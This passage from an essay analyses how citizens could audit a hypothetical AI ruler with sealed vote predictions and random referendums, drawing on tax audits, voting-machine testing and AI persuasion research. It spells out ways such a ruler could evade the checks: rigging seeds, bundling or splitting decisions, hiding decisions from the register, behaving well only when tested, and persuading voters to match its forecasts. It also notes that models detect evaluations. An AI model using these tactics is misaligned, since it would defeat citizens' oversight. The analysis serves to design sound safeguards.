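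Language models may also contain information about voters that doesn't appear in their answers. A team from Munich and Bayreuth examined the internal workings of seven models as they predicted votes in six national elections. A model might answer "Party X" while its internal state linked the voter just as strongly to Party Y. Using this hidden information can improve forecasts, according to the University of Bayreuth's *How AI Predicts Voting Decisions* (2026), though the researchers still consider real surveys indispensable for under-represented groups. A ruler would have far more information than any of these systems, including years of records about the actual population.

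Some errors would probably remain. Predictions sealed in January can't account for a scandal in June. If an AI ruler faced the same mix of questions as Swiss voters and its predicted vote shares were typically off by one percentage point, near-ties alone would give it an error rate of about 3 percent. An error limit of 1 percent would then remove an excellent forecaster from power, and even a limit of 5 percent would leave little margin for other errors.

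High scores on past votes are even weaker evidence about a future AI ruler than today's failures are. A ruler that had read every newspaper could recall all 48 Swiss results perfectly without being able to predict a 49th. Instructing it to ignore those results would not solve the problem, nor would its assurance that it had forgotten them. Zhang and Stadie offer ways to measure memorisation, such as comparing a model with a similar one whose training ended earlier. But people may have no similar system to compare with a superintelligent ruler, and its training may never stop.

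Sealing a prediction before the vote ensures that the model can't be remembering the result. It also stops researchers from choosing the model, wording or scoring rule that best fits the result. The test could start long before any AI has power. Before each Swiss voting day, an AI company could publish a hash of its model's predicted yes share for every question, then reveal the predictions after the count.

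## Random tax audits in the United States and Denmark

Sealed predictions are of little use if the ruler can choose which ones are put to a vote. Tax authorities have decades of experience with random draws that people want to avoid or rig. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits a random sample of taxpayers each year, and in 2022 it faced suspicions that someone had used the draw to target a president's enemies.

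Ordinary audits target returns that look suspicious, so they reveal little about the rest. The National Research Program audits a stratified random sample, drawn separately from groups such as the self-employed, and uses the results to estimate how much tax goes unpaid. *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, gives the shortfall for 2014–2016 as $496 billion a year, about 15 percent of the tax owed.

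### Comey and McCabe

In July 2022, the New York Times reported that the program had picked James Comey's tax return for 2017 and Andrew McCabe's for 2019. Both men had led the FBI, which investigated ties between Russia and Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, and both lost their jobs under Trump, according to Federal Times' *Tax audits of Comey, McCabe were random, inspector general says* (2022). The New York Times later reported that Trump had repeatedly told his chief of staff to "get the IRS on" them, as The Trusted Professional's *TIGTA Report* notes. Trump said he knew nothing about the audits.

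The IRS said it had selected about 5,000 of 153 million returns for 2017 and about 8,000 of 154 million for 2019, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Trump enemies' tax audits under review*. If every return had the same odds, the chance of picking both men in those years was about one in 590 million. That overstates the coincidence, because nobody had named the pair in advance. If auditing any of a hundred Trump opponents would have caused the same alarm, the chance of picking at least two of them over the two years was about one in 28,000. The odds also differ between groups of taxpayers, and these two may have belonged to groups that are selected more often. Former IRS officials told Tax Notes (2022) that the agency was probably innocent.

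According to Accounting Today's *Comey and McCabe weren't targeted for tax audits, TIGTA finds*, the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration examined the sampling process and software and interviewed officials, including the then-commissioner of the IRS. At the IRS's request, a contractor who had not worked on either draw repeated both with the original seeds and got the same returns. The inspector general concluded that the original samples were random and that the software contained no malicious code to force anyone's selection. The inspector general also found no evidence that the Trump administration had told the IRS to target anyone through the program.

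After the original draws, the IRS cut each year's sample from more than 10,900 returns to 4,000 because it lacked the staff to audit them all. This required new random seeds, which officials did not record before using them. The inspector general warned that someone could therefore have chosen seeds that kept particular taxpayers in the sample.

An official who wanted to keep a particular return could easily have done so by trying about three seeds, because each return had about a 37 percent chance of staying in the sample after the cut. Repeating the calculation wouldn't have exposed this, since a seed gives the same sample however it was chosen. But the cut could only keep people who were already in the sample, and most of the coincidence lay in the original draw. The Hill's *Treasury watchdog finds no Trump retribution evidence in Comey, McCabe audits* quotes Eric Toder, a former Treasury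 tax official, who couldn't rule out tampering at this stage but was "99.99 percent sure" that there had been none.

The inspector general also found a programming error dating from 2010. For most returns, the software jumped back to an earlier place in its file of random numbers instead of taking the next one, so it didn't select quite the sample the IRS's plan called for. Since the contractor's results matched the originals, the contractor must have reproduced the error. Someone who wrote a new program from the plan alone would have drawn a different sample and might have found the error years earlier.

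The IRS now scores returns with AI models before it draws the sample. For the 2021 tax year, it used those scores to select 4,000 returns. It drew 1,500 at random, giving every return some chance of selection, and chose the other 2,500 because the models predicted large corrections.

In 2024, GAO found that no set of documents was complete enough for an analyst to run the models, which would have made it hard to repeat the draw as the contractor did. GAO reports that the IRS had finished much of this documentation by August 2025, but that its work on a process for validating the models was on hold.

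### Evasion that auditors miss

Examiners miss some evasion even when taxpayers are chosen at random. For 2014–2016, their audits implied that individuals' underreporting cost the government $145 billion a year. The IRS compares its examiners' results to estimate what the best examiner would have found, which raises the total to $278 billion. For people who run a business alone, such as plumbers and gig workers, this correction raises the estimate from $34 billion to $80 billion.

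IRS officials told GAO they don't know whether this method produces estimates that are too high or too low. It can't detect evasion that every examiner misses, and it can exaggerate the total if some examiners report evasion that isn't there. In a trial on returns with more than $30 million of income, specialists in wealthy taxpayers generally identified different potential problems than the usual examiners did.

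A search for decisions missing from the register also needs this kind of correction, but a vote count does not, because the count itself determines whether the prediction was right. Suppose two teams search separately, one finds 20 missing decisions, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's decisions, so it probably found about half of all missing decisions. That suggests there are about 30, of which the teams have found 25. Like the tax estimate, this one leaves out decisions that neither team could ever find, and a superintelligent ruler might hide most missing decisions that well.

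### Tampering with the seed

A ruler that could choose the seed could easily pass the audit. If 50 of its 1,000 predictions are false and it knows which, about one seed in 24 selects 60 decisions that include none of them. With 100 false predictions, about one seed in 700 works, and with 200, about one in a million, but a computer could try a million seeds in seconds.

The ruler might be able to rig the sample without choosing the seed. If the draw depends on both the seed and the root of the sealed predictions, a ruler that knows the seed can reseal the same predictions with new salts until it gets a sample it likes. Publishing a single root before the dice roll prevents this.

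It could also look for an excuse to draw again, such as a technical fault or a shortage of polling staff. A staff shortage at the IRS led to its undocumented seeds. A better method is to use one seed to put all 1,000 decisions in random order and hold votes on the first 60. If the country can hold only 50, officials drop the last ten without drawing a new seed. To discourage invented shortages, auditors could count every dropped vote as an error.

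Several parties can contribute to the seed, so nobody has to trust any one of them. A court, the opposition parties and some foreign universities could each choose a random twenty-digit number and commit to it before anyone reveals theirs. Officials then add the numbers and keep the last twenty digits of the total. If even one contributor chose at random and kept the number secret until everyone had committed, the others could not have chosen their numbers to steer the result.

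Whoever reveals last can work out the total before anyone else and, if they dislike it, claim to have lost their number. If the rules then leave that number out, the last contributor has in effect chosen between two seeds. Five colluding contributors who reveal last can choose among 32. With 50 false predictions, they would have about a three in four chance of finding a seed that avoids all 50. To prevent this, contributors could hand in their numbers in sealed envelopes that other people open.

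A public randomness beacon publishes new random numbers on a fixed schedule. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has run one that issues 512 random bits every minute. A law could require using the value from a particular minute after the sealing deadline, but everyone would have to trust the institute not to know or choose the value early. The drand network divides this trust among organisations that each hold part of a secret key. A minimum number of them must cooperate to produce each value. A member that refuses to take part can't change the result, but a group large enough to produce the values could also calculate them in advance.

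Commitments and beacons depend on the ruler being unable to break the cryptography or take over enough of the computers involved. Using several contributors depends on the ruler being unable to bribe, deceive or persuade all of them. Both assumptions are doubtful for a superintelligence, particularly one that the contributors consult every day.

Rolling dice in a crowded hall requires fewer assumptions. A machine with good cameras might predict a die just before it lands, but the predictions would have been sealed days earlier. To cheat, the ruler would have to load the dice or recruit the people rolling them. Officials could add together the dice result, a beacon value and the numbers in the envelopes, opening the envelopes last so that anyone tampering with the dice or the beacon would not know what number to aim for.

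The software that turns the seed into a sample can also fail, as the IRS's error shows. Drawing 60 numbered balls from a drum of 1,000 would avoid the need for software, provided someone mixed the balls well.

### Tampering with the register

Leaving a decision out of the register is the crudest way to avoid a vote. Denying legal force to unlisted decisions helps when a court has something to strike down, such as a new tax, but it helps less with a quiet order to a police chief or a deliberate failure to act.

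The ruler could also bundle decisions. If 35 percent of voters support a surveillance law and 75 percent support a tax cut, the two might get 60 percent as a single proposal. The ruler could predict that result accurately and pass the audit while imposing a law that most people reject. Swiss popular initiatives must keep to one subject, and the same rule could apply to the register. Opposition parties could also have the right to demand that the ruler split a bundle before it seals its predictions.

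Splitting decisions into more entries makes random votes less likely to catch false predictions. If 50 of 1,000 predictions are false, 60 votes have about a 4 percent chance of missing them all. Adding 4,000 trivial entries, such as one for every street sign the ruler repaints, raises that chance to about 55 percent. Sampling in proportion to stakes largely prevents this, because trivial entries would rarely be selected and splitting a grave decision into small parts wouldn't reduce its chance of facing a vote.

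Voters might approve a dozen harmless-looking purchases of cameras, databases and software without realising that together they make up a surveillance system they would reject. Someone has to notice the connection and list the system as one decision. Journalists and opposition politicians often manage this against an ordinary government, but they might not understand a superintelligence's plan until it was complete.

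### What unannounced audits found in Denmark

Even a fair random draw has to give people a reason to be honest. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues tested this with the Danish tax agency on about 42,800 taxpayers in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat* (2010). In 2007, the agency thoroughly audited a random half without warning and left the other half alone, even if their returns looked suspicious. The audited taxpayers didn't know they were part of a study.

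Evasion came to 37 percent of self-reported income, but only 0.3 percent of income that a third party, such as an employer or bank, also reported to the agency. Since third parties reported about 95 percent of all income, overall evasion was about 1.8 percent.

The 37 percent figure may be misleading because self-reported gains and losses almost cancel out, leaving a small total to divide by. For positive amounts alone, the rates were 15.8 percent for self-reported income and 0.2 percent for income reported by third parties. The audits also missed evasion that left no trace, so the true rates were probably higher. GAO reports a similar pattern in the United States, where taxpayers misreport about 55 percent of income with little or no third-party reporting and about 1 percent of income with a lot of it.

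The self-employed were not simply less honest than other people. When a third party reported their business income, they evaded only 0.9 percent of it. (The researchers did not assign third-party reporting at random, so other differences between types of income may explain part of the gap.)

The same method could make the decision register more complete. Ministries, banks, courts and army units could each file a list of the instructions they received from the ruler, and clerks could compare these lists with the register. The Danish system works as long as employers don't collude with their staff to hide wages. If copies of the ruler ran the ministries and banks, no third parties would be left to report its instructions.

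### What the warning letters changed

The year after the audits, audited taxpayers raised their reported income by an average of 2,554 kroner more than the others, or about 45 percent of the evasion the audits had uncovered. Kleven and colleagues think the experience made people believe they were more likely to be caught. Earlier American studies of random audits had found no clear effect, but those taxpayers knew they had been selected at random. A ruler would also know that the votes were chosen at random, so facing 60 votes one year would give it no reason to expect more the next.

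In spring 2008, about a month before the deadline for correcting tax returns, the agency sent letters to some of the employees in the sample. It told a third of the employees that it would certainly audit them, and another third that it would audit half of their group. The rest got no letter.

Among taxpayers who got no letter, 13.4 percent changed the income on their pre-filled returns. Getting either letter raised that share by 1.65 percentage points, or about 12 percent, and almost all of the extra changes increased taxable income. The letter announcing a guaranteed audit had about twice the effect of the letter announcing a 50 percent chance of one.

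This is a small response given that the usual audit rate was 4.2 percent. Most of these people had little income that only they reported, and even a guaranteed audit may miss undeclared cash. But a referendum would usually expose a badly wrong prediction, so the chance of detection for the ruler is close to the chance of a vote.

### When cheating pays

A simple model shows how large a penalty has to be. Someone evades one dollar of tax. With probability p, the agency detects it and collects the dollar plus a penalty of θ dollars. Otherwise the evader keeps the dollar. The expected gain is

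(1 − p) × 1 − p × θ = 1 − p(1 + θ)

so cheating pays when p(1 + θ) is below 1.

At an audit rate of 4.2 percent, the penalty would have to be nearly 23 times the evaded tax to deter cheating, even if auditors found everything. Danish fines are far lower, and officials rarely impose them because it is hard to distinguish fraud from honest mistakes. Danes still pay most of their tax, largely because third-party reports make detection almost certain for most income, so cheating would gain them almost nothing even without a penalty.

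Kleven and colleagues add that p also rises with the amount hidden. Someone who hides another dollar risks exposing all the money they have already hidden. Their fuller condition for evading more is that

p(1 + θ)(1 + ε) is below 1

where ε is the percentage increase in p when evasion rises by 1 percent.

A false prediction has a 6 percent chance of facing a vote. The vote is binding, so if voters reject the measure, the ruler loses it and also incurs the penalty. Under the simple condition, the penalty has to be nearly 16 times as large as the measure's value to the ruler.

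An audit that allows for honest mistakes also leaves room for deliberate ones. In the version with 124 votes and two permitted errors, a ruler that can predict every vote perfectly could falsely claim majority support for ten unpopular measures it badly wants. On average, about nine of them would never go to a vote, and the ruler would fail the audit only about 12 percent of the time. Fear of losing power would deter it only if that loss were about 75 times as bad as giving up one of the measures. Punishing only deliberate errors wouldn't solve this, because auditors would have the same trouble as the Danish tax inspectors in telling which errors were deliberate.

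### Penalties for a ruler that controls enforcement

These calculations assume that someone other than the ruler can enforce the penalty. A fine won't deter a ruler that controls the treasury, and a court order can't be enforced against one that commands the police. If the ruler can block the penalty, θ is zero in practice. If it can also ignore the vote, it loses nothing by cheating, even when detection is certain.

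Losing power is the most plausible penalty, and it would be easiest to enforce if it happened automatically. The ruler's authority could expire on December 31 unless an elected parliament certified that the ruler had passed the audit. No one would then have to act to remove a ruler that failed.

The rule should treat missing results as a failure, because a government can delay an audit without falsifying it. The IRS was due to update its estimate of unpaid tax in fall 2025, according to the Tax Policy Center's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*. In November 2026, the estimate for 2022 was still the latest, according to EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest*. An audit can also lose staff. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the IRS research group, which draws the random samples, lost 63 employees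 who had been working on AI.

Automatic expiry works only if people still control something the ruler needs, such as the electricity for its data centres or an army that will refuse its orders. If machines under the ruler's control do all the work these people did, it can keep governing after its legal authority ends.

A harsher penalty could also backfire, because a ruler with more to lose by failing has more to gain by rigging the random draw or bribing the people who run it. A smaller penalty, such as losing control of housing policy for a year, would reduce that temptation but also deter less cheating. Holding more votes makes a smaller penalty sufficient. With 300 votes on a register of 1,000, which random-sample voting could make affordable, a penalty worth about 2.3 times the measure would deter a single false prediction.

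## Voting-machine tests and recognising the check

A ruler that can't rig the draw might still cheat by behaving well only where it expects a check. Election experts have long worried about a similar problem, that malicious software could let a voting machine work correctly only when it detects a test.

### A mock election on election day

Before an election, American officials feed each voting machine a set of ballots with known votes and check the totals. *Logic and Accuracy Testing* (2022), a review of this routine in all fifty states, traces it to the lever machines of the early 1900s. The test can catch faults such as a scanner set up for the wrong ballot layout, but not software that uses the clock in every machine to start miscounting only on election day.

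Parallel testing moves the test to election day. Officials take some randomly chosen machines out of service, and staff cast scripted votes on them while the public votes on the others. If a machine's totals differ from those the script should produce, video recordings show whether a tester pressed the wrong button.

California tested machines this way in a special election on November 8, 2005. According to the California Secretary of State's *Parallel Monitoring Program Report of Findings* (2005), officials drew two machines in each of six counties, and testers cast 101 scripted votes on each between 7 a.m. and 8 p.m. Some scripts included using another language or changing a selection, as real voters do. The machines recorded every vote correctly.

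That result does not rule out occasional altered votes or malicious software on a small share of machines. A machine that altered 1 percent of votes at random would have had a 36 percent chance of recording all 101 votes correctly. If malicious software had infected one machine in twenty, a random draw of 12 would have missed every infected machine about 54 percent of the time.

Brazil runs a similar test nationwide. On the day before the vote, officials draw machines in public or let oversight bodies choose them, then replace them at the polling places, according to TRE-RS (2024), the electoral court of Rio Grande do Sul. Lucena (2026) reported in *TRE inicia auditoria das urnas eletrônicas para as eleições de 2026* that the state of Pernambuco planned to test 25 machines on October 4, 2026. By 10 a.m. that day, the test had found no problems anywhere in the country, according to Correio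 do Povo's *TSE*.

Rules from Brazil's highest electoral court, the TSE (2026), also provide for a more realistic test at polling places. Volunteer voters unlock the test machine with their biometric data, such as a fingerprint, and testers then enter the votes. Without the volunteers, malicious software might recognise a test by the missing fingerprints.

### The Volkswagen problem

The best-known case of a product recognising its own test is the Volkswagen scandal of 2015. The company had programmed diesel cars to reduce their emissions only during official tests. The US Environmental Protection Agency found that the software detected tests from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly changes when a car runs on rollers in a laboratory. Security researchers now sometimes call similar tricks "Volkswagen attacks", according to *Improving the Security of United States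 Elections with Robust Optimization* (Crimmins, Halderman and Sturt, 2023).

Malicious software could use similar clues to recognise parallel testing. Stark and Xie (2019), in *Testing Cannot Tell Whether Ballot-Marking Devices Alter Election Outcomes*, point out that testers will probably use a set-aside machine differently from how voters use the others. Testing once an hour or skipping tests when the polling place is busy would also be predictable.

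Software could also wait for a signal before it starts cheating. *On the security of ballot marking devices* (Wallach, 2019) gives the example of an accomplice who enters a write-in vote for Mickey Mouse on a machine in use at the polls, after which the software starts changing votes. Testers who don't know the signal will almost never enter it by chance. But this plan needs accomplices at the polls, any of whom could be caught or reveal it.

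### Can anyone test enough?

Stark and Wallach disagree about ballot-marking devices, touchscreen machines that print a voter's choices on paper. If a device prints the wrong name and the voter doesn't notice, even a perfect recount will confirm the wrong result. *They may look and look, yet not see* (Stark and Xie, 2019) argues that no practical amount of testing can rule this out.

If a device alters 1 percent of votes at random, catching it with 95 percent probability takes about 300 tests, by the same formula that gives the number of holdout referendums. But a device handles only about 140 voters a day, so testing it that thoroughly would leave no time for voters. Officials could spread the tests over many devices, but they can't be sure that all the devices run the same software.

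An intelligent attacker wouldn't alter votes at random. The software could alter a vote depending on the language, the text size, the time of day or how long the voter takes. Stark and Xie count about 6 million combinations for a ballot with only three contests and two candidates in each, and 3.4 × 10^48 for a more realistic American ballot.

Suppose the software switches half of Bob's votes to Alice, but only when voters use English, take more than ten minutes and change at least two selections. Five test votes for Bob that meet these conditions would have a 97 percent chance of exposing the switch and would take at least 50 minutes. Because testers don't know that Bob is the victim, they would have to repeat the tests for the other three candidates and for blank votes, which would take more than four hours in total. All of these tests would miss software that targets voters who take five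 to seven minutes.

Testers could concentrate on the most common ways of voting, but they would first have to learn what those are. Stark and Xie calculate that reliably detecting changes to 5 percent of votes would require observing more than a million voters in detail, even if testers could then run unlimited tests. In 2020, 99.7 percent of US jurisdictions had fewer voters than that. Watching voters so closely would also violate ballot secrecy.

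In a reply to early drafts by Stark, Wallach proposes testing voting machines at unpredictable times while they are in service. The number of tests needed to catch a given rate of cheating hardly depends on how many people vote, so the burden is light for a large county. Harris County, Texas, counted about 1.2 million ballots in November 2018. Wallach estimates that teams at its 52 early-voting centres could run about 500 tests if each team averaged less than one a day before election day and about three on the day itself. Those tests would have a 99.3 percent chance of catching software that altered 1 percent of votes. To make the tests realistic, officials would base the test scripts on past ballots, machine logs and experiments with volunteers.

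Wallach concedes that this works poorly for small contests. Voters in Baytown, a city in Harris County, cast roughly 9,000 votes on its local propositions. If software altered 400 of them, 300 tests spread over the county would have about a 10 percent chance of detecting the change. Officials would need other warning signs, such as an unusual number of voters asking for a fresh ballot, to know where to send more testers.

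Wallach's plan looks adequate against software that cheats at random in a large county. The figure of a million voters comes from a worst-case calculation, and real voters are probably easier to imitate than it assumes. But Stark and Xie also assume that the attacker knows the testing plan and understands voters better than the testers do. Those assumptions may be too pessimistic for an ordinary hacker, but they are reasonable for a superintelligent ruler.

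### AI models that recognise tests

AI models can often tell when someone is testing them. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, showed models a mixture of tests and ordinary uses. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and 92 percent for the human comparison group. Newer models may well do better.

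Recognising a test can also change what a model does. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI looked for covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and found evidence that models took fewer of them when they were aware of being tested. Good behaviour in a test that a model can recognise is therefore weak evidence that it will behave well elsewhere.

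### What sealing prevents

Auditors using a holdout referendum don't have to imitate voters. Wallach considers an ideal test in which auditors look over the shoulders of randomly chosen voters and check their printouts, as do Stark and Xie. In a contest with 4,470 voters and 23 altered votes, checking 546 printouts would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one altered vote. Ballot secrecy rules this out at a polling place. But the decisions in a ruler's register are public, so auditors can sample real decisions and don't need scripts.

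Stark and Xie note that auditing a trustworthy paper record is easier than testing a voting machine, because errors remain on the paper for auditors to find, whereas testers have to observe the software making an error. Sealed predictions give referendum auditors such a record. A ruler can't improve a sealed prediction after learning which decisions were drawn for a referendum, whereas a Volkswagen could reduce its emissions once its software recognised a test.

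### Decisions that never go to a vote

Sealing doesn't help with decisions that have no chance of being drawn. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 decisions in the register can be drawn for a vote and the other 400 can't, perhaps because they concern defence or policing. The ruler could then predict consent carefully for the 600 and carelessly, or dishonestly, for the rest.

| Kind of decision | Number | Error rate | Wrong predictions |
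|---|---|---|---|
| May go to a vote | 600 | 1% | 6 |
| Never goes to a vote | 400 | 30% | 120 |
| Whole register | 1,000 | 12.6% | 126 |

On average, the audit will report an error rate of 1 percent, although the true rate is 12.6 percent. With 60 votes, it has a 53 percent chance of finding no errors. If officials drew the 60 from the whole register, they would find seven or eight errors on average, and the chance of finding none would be less than one in 3,000.

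Holding more votes doesn't correct this. If officials put all 600 eligible decisions to a vote, they would find exactly six errors but learn nothing about the 400 exempt decisions. They could say only that the error rate for the whole register lies between 0.6 percent, if all 400 exempt predictions are right, and 40.6 percent, if all are wrong. Auditors should therefore report which decisions could have been drawn and make no claims about the rest. The positive-probability theorem for decision markets suggests that the ruler has no incentive to predict the exempt decisions accurately.

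Officials might exempt the army without changing the law, by holding the draw fairly and then quietly cancelling any vote that would embarrass it. If the register contains 20 army decisions a year, an honest draw of 60 decisions from 1,000 would select none of them in about 29 percent of years. This would happen five years in a row by chance only about 0.2 percent of the time, so after five such years the ruler could be fairly confident that army decisions were exempt.

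Journalists could make the same calculation from the public list of votes, but narrow exemptions would be harder for them to detect. If the register contains only three decisions a year about spying on foreign embassies, a fair draw would select none of them in 83 percent of years. The public might need more than a decade to become suspicious, while a ruler that handles officials' correspondence could learn of the exemption immediately. Officials should therefore publish every drawn decision that they cancel or postpone, with the reason. If a decision has to stay secret, they should at least publish its register number.

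### Once the vote is announced

Testers can try to keep a voting machine from detecting a test, but the ruler will always know about a referendum. Brazil randomly selects machines for testing the day before the election, and in 2005 California set its test machines aside one to two weeks ahead. Voters need longer than that to consider a question, so the ruler will have weeks to change how it handles the decision.

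Suppose the register contains 50 reforms of welfare benefits and the dice select three for a referendum. The ruler could write clear guidance for those three, hire extra staff and compensate people who would lose money, while leaving the other 47 with confusing forms and long delays. Voters could then approve the three, as predicted, although they might have rejected them if the ruler had handled them like the rest. Advance notice had a similar effect on Danish taxpayers, who corrected their returns more often after a letter told them they might be audited.

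If an AI handles the decisions that go to a vote more carefully than the rest, the audit could miss most of its errors. Suppose 60 of 1,000 decisions go to a vote, and voters would contradict 2 percent of the AI's predictions on those and 15 percent on the other 940. The votes would reveal about one error, while about 141 of the untested predictions would be wrong.

One partial defence is to require the ruler to list each proposal's budget, staffing and timetable in the register before the draw, and to forbid it by law to improve only the decisions drawn. It would still have some discretion, since two offices with the same budget can treat people very differently. Inspectors could check for such differences by comparing the 60 held-out decisions with 60 others, chosen by a second dice roll after the ruler had begun carrying them out. If delays and complaints were much rarer among the held-out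 decisions, the audit's result would be weak evidence about the rest.

Voting after the fact, already an option for urgent decisions, would also help here. At the end of the year, officials would roll dice to select measures, and voters would keep or repeal them. The ruler would have to handle every eligible decision well, because any of them might be selected. This method would not work for irreversible decisions.

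A country could split the 60 votes, drawing 30 decisions before the ruler acts and 30 afterwards, and compare the error rates. The rates would naturally differ somewhat, because the later votes are harder to predict. With so few votes, only a large gap would be noticeable. If the error rates were 2 and 15 percent, auditors would expect zero or one error in the first group and four or five in the second.

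## Swiss politicians and influence over the vote itself

Once the ruler knows which questions are on the ballot, it can try to sway the vote toward the result it predicted. Sealing prevents the ruler from changing its prediction, but voters can still change their minds.

Suppose the ruler seals a prediction that 52 percent of voters will approve a rent law, but only 49 percent support it. A vote without interference would expose the error. But if 3,000 of every 100,000 voters switch from no to yes, the result matches the prediction exactly, and the law passes if just 1,001 of every 100,000 switch.

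If the ruler campaigns only on the laws randomly selected for a referendum, other laws that most people oppose can take effect without a vote, and the audit would not detect this.

### What one seat in parliament changed

Swiss referendums give some idea of how far people in power can move a binding vote. Kläy, Eichenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Makers as Decision-Shapers*, studied 263 national votes held between 1996 and 2026. Parliament voted on each proposal first, on average 256 days before the public voted on the same text.

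Voters who elect supporters of a proposal probably favor it already, so simply comparing cantons would exaggerate the politicians' influence. Kläy and colleagues therefore looked at close races for a canton's last seat in which one candidate supported the proposal and the other opposed it. Luck largely decides such races, so voters in cantons where the supporter barely won should favor the proposal about as much, on average, as voters in cantons where the supporter barely lost. If the first group then votes yes more often, the supporter's election is the likely reason.

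This method is called a regression discontinuity design. The researchers arrange the races by the supporter's margin, from heavy defeats to easy wins, and fit a separate line to the yes shares on each side of zero. Public opinion should change gradually along this scale, so a jump at zero measures the effect of winning the seat. Some narrow losers entered parliament later because a winner resigned, so winning raised a supporter's chance of holding the seat by only about 78 percentage points. The researchers correct for this by dividing the jump in the yes share by 0.78.

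The data cover 263 votes in 26 cantons, which gives 6,838 results. In 1,366 of them, the last candidate elected and the first one to miss out disagreed about the proposal, and in 748 of those the race between them was close enough for the main estimate. Having a supporter in the seat instead of an opponent raised the canton's yes share by about 8.7 percentage points.

The effect was 4.4 points on proposals that voters found complex and 5.3 points on those they found important. The researchers found no clear effect on simple or unimportant proposals. This fits their explanation that people look to politicians for guidance when a question is hard to judge. They also found no effect on turnout, which suggests that voters changed their minds. However, they tested national turnout, which a change in one canton would barely affect.

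### How far to trust the 8.7 points

The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. An earlier version of the paper, *Decision-Makers as Decision-Shapers* (2025), covered 254 votes and estimated it at 6.9 points. In the 2026 version, including races with margins up to twice as wide lowers the estimate to 5.6 points, and keeping only the very closest races raises it to more than 21. Adjusting for the recommendations of parliament and the government raises it to 17.

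The results by canton size are also odd. The estimate is close to zero in cantons with fewer than six seats and about 25 points in larger ones, yet one legislator should matter most where there are only a few. One legislator among six or more is unlikely to move a whole canton by 25 points, so some of the measured effect may come from other differences between the cantons.

Even a correct estimate would apply only to close races between candidates who disagreed. Kläy and colleagues say the estimate is not an average for all referendums. Politicians who barely won may campaign harder than those with safe seats, and in a national campaign the two sides' efforts partly cancel out. An AI ruler might have more influence than a Swiss legislator because it has no comparable opponent, or less because people distrust it.

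If an effect of 8.7 points did apply to the rent law, support would rise from 49 to 57.7 percent. The law would pass, but the result would exceed the sealed prediction of 52 percent by more than five points, so the audit would still record an error. A ruler that planned its campaign in advance would avoid this by sealing a prediction of 57 percent.

### What AI persuasion experiments have found

AI systems are already good at changing opinions in conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people in Britain. Talking for about nine minutes with one of the leading models moved people's agreement with a political statement by roughly 9 to 12 points on a 100-point scale.

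Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) then compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They let the debaters choose the topics and paid them to prepare. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points further. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human.

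The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Conversations with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. People could hardly tell when their partner was making things up.

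Most of the effect fades. In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42 percent of it remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, it fell from 12.9 points initially to 1.9 points five to ten months later. This fading offers an auditor little reassurance, because the ruler needs the effect to last only until the polls close.

These experiments measured opinions, and a changed opinion doesn't always lead to action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that AI conversations raised the share of people signing a real petition by more than ten percentage points. But the approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that won the most signatures, so nobody can convert a shift in opinion directly into a number of votes.

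Paid conversations about politics also differ from everyday use of a chatbot. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot to use for ordinary tasks. For some, the chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an unmodified chatbot and had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy at the end.

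If the question had been on a ballot, eight weeks of hidden persuasion would have moved the vote by about 1 point, which is within the margin of error, while the single open conversation would have moved it by 21 points. The hidden version was weak partly because the subject seldom came up. Of the people assigned to it, 40 percent never encountered the argument, and those who did weren't moved much either.

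If each conversation raised support by 21 points among the voters reached, talking to about 5 percent of voters would lift support for the rent law from 49 percent to just over 50. Opponents of the basic income moved only about half as far as supporters did, so the ruler might need to reach more people. Hidden persuasion would leave support for the law at about 50 percent, so it could pass or fail.

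Velez and colleagues see a natural limit on manipulation, because users noticed the bias and became less willing to keep using the chatbot. Unlike a company, a ruler that runs the tax office and the hospitals doesn't have to worry about losing customers, and it can talk to people openly whenever they need something from it.

### Forecasts that stay correct after publication

The ruler could also influence voters by announcing how it expects them to vote. Some people join the side expected to win, which is called the bandwagon effect, and others join the side expected to lose, the underdog effect. A published forecast can still be correct when voters react to it. Herbert Simon proved this for elections in *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions* (1954). *The Predictability of Social Behavior*, by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani (1954), gives a similar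 proof for a published price forecast that changes how much producers supply.

Let V(f) be the percentage who vote yes after reading a forecast of f percent. The forecast is correct if

V(f) = f

If the ruler publishes a forecast of 0, the result can't be lower than the forecast, and if it publishes 100, the result can't be higher. So if V changes without sudden jumps, at least one forecast from 0 to 100 must equal the result that follows its publication.

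Suppose 49 percent would vote yes on the rent law if nobody published a forecast, and a published forecast below 50 percent lowers the yes vote by half a point for each point below 50. If the ruler publishes 49, the result is 48.5 and the forecast is wrong. If it publishes 48, the result is 48 and the forecast is correct. The ruler can therefore publish an accurate forecast, as long as it knows how people will react.

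The proof fails if the yes vote can jump in response to a small change in the published forecast. For example, if 60 percent vote yes when the forecast is below 50 percent and 40 percent vote yes otherwise, no published forecast can be right.

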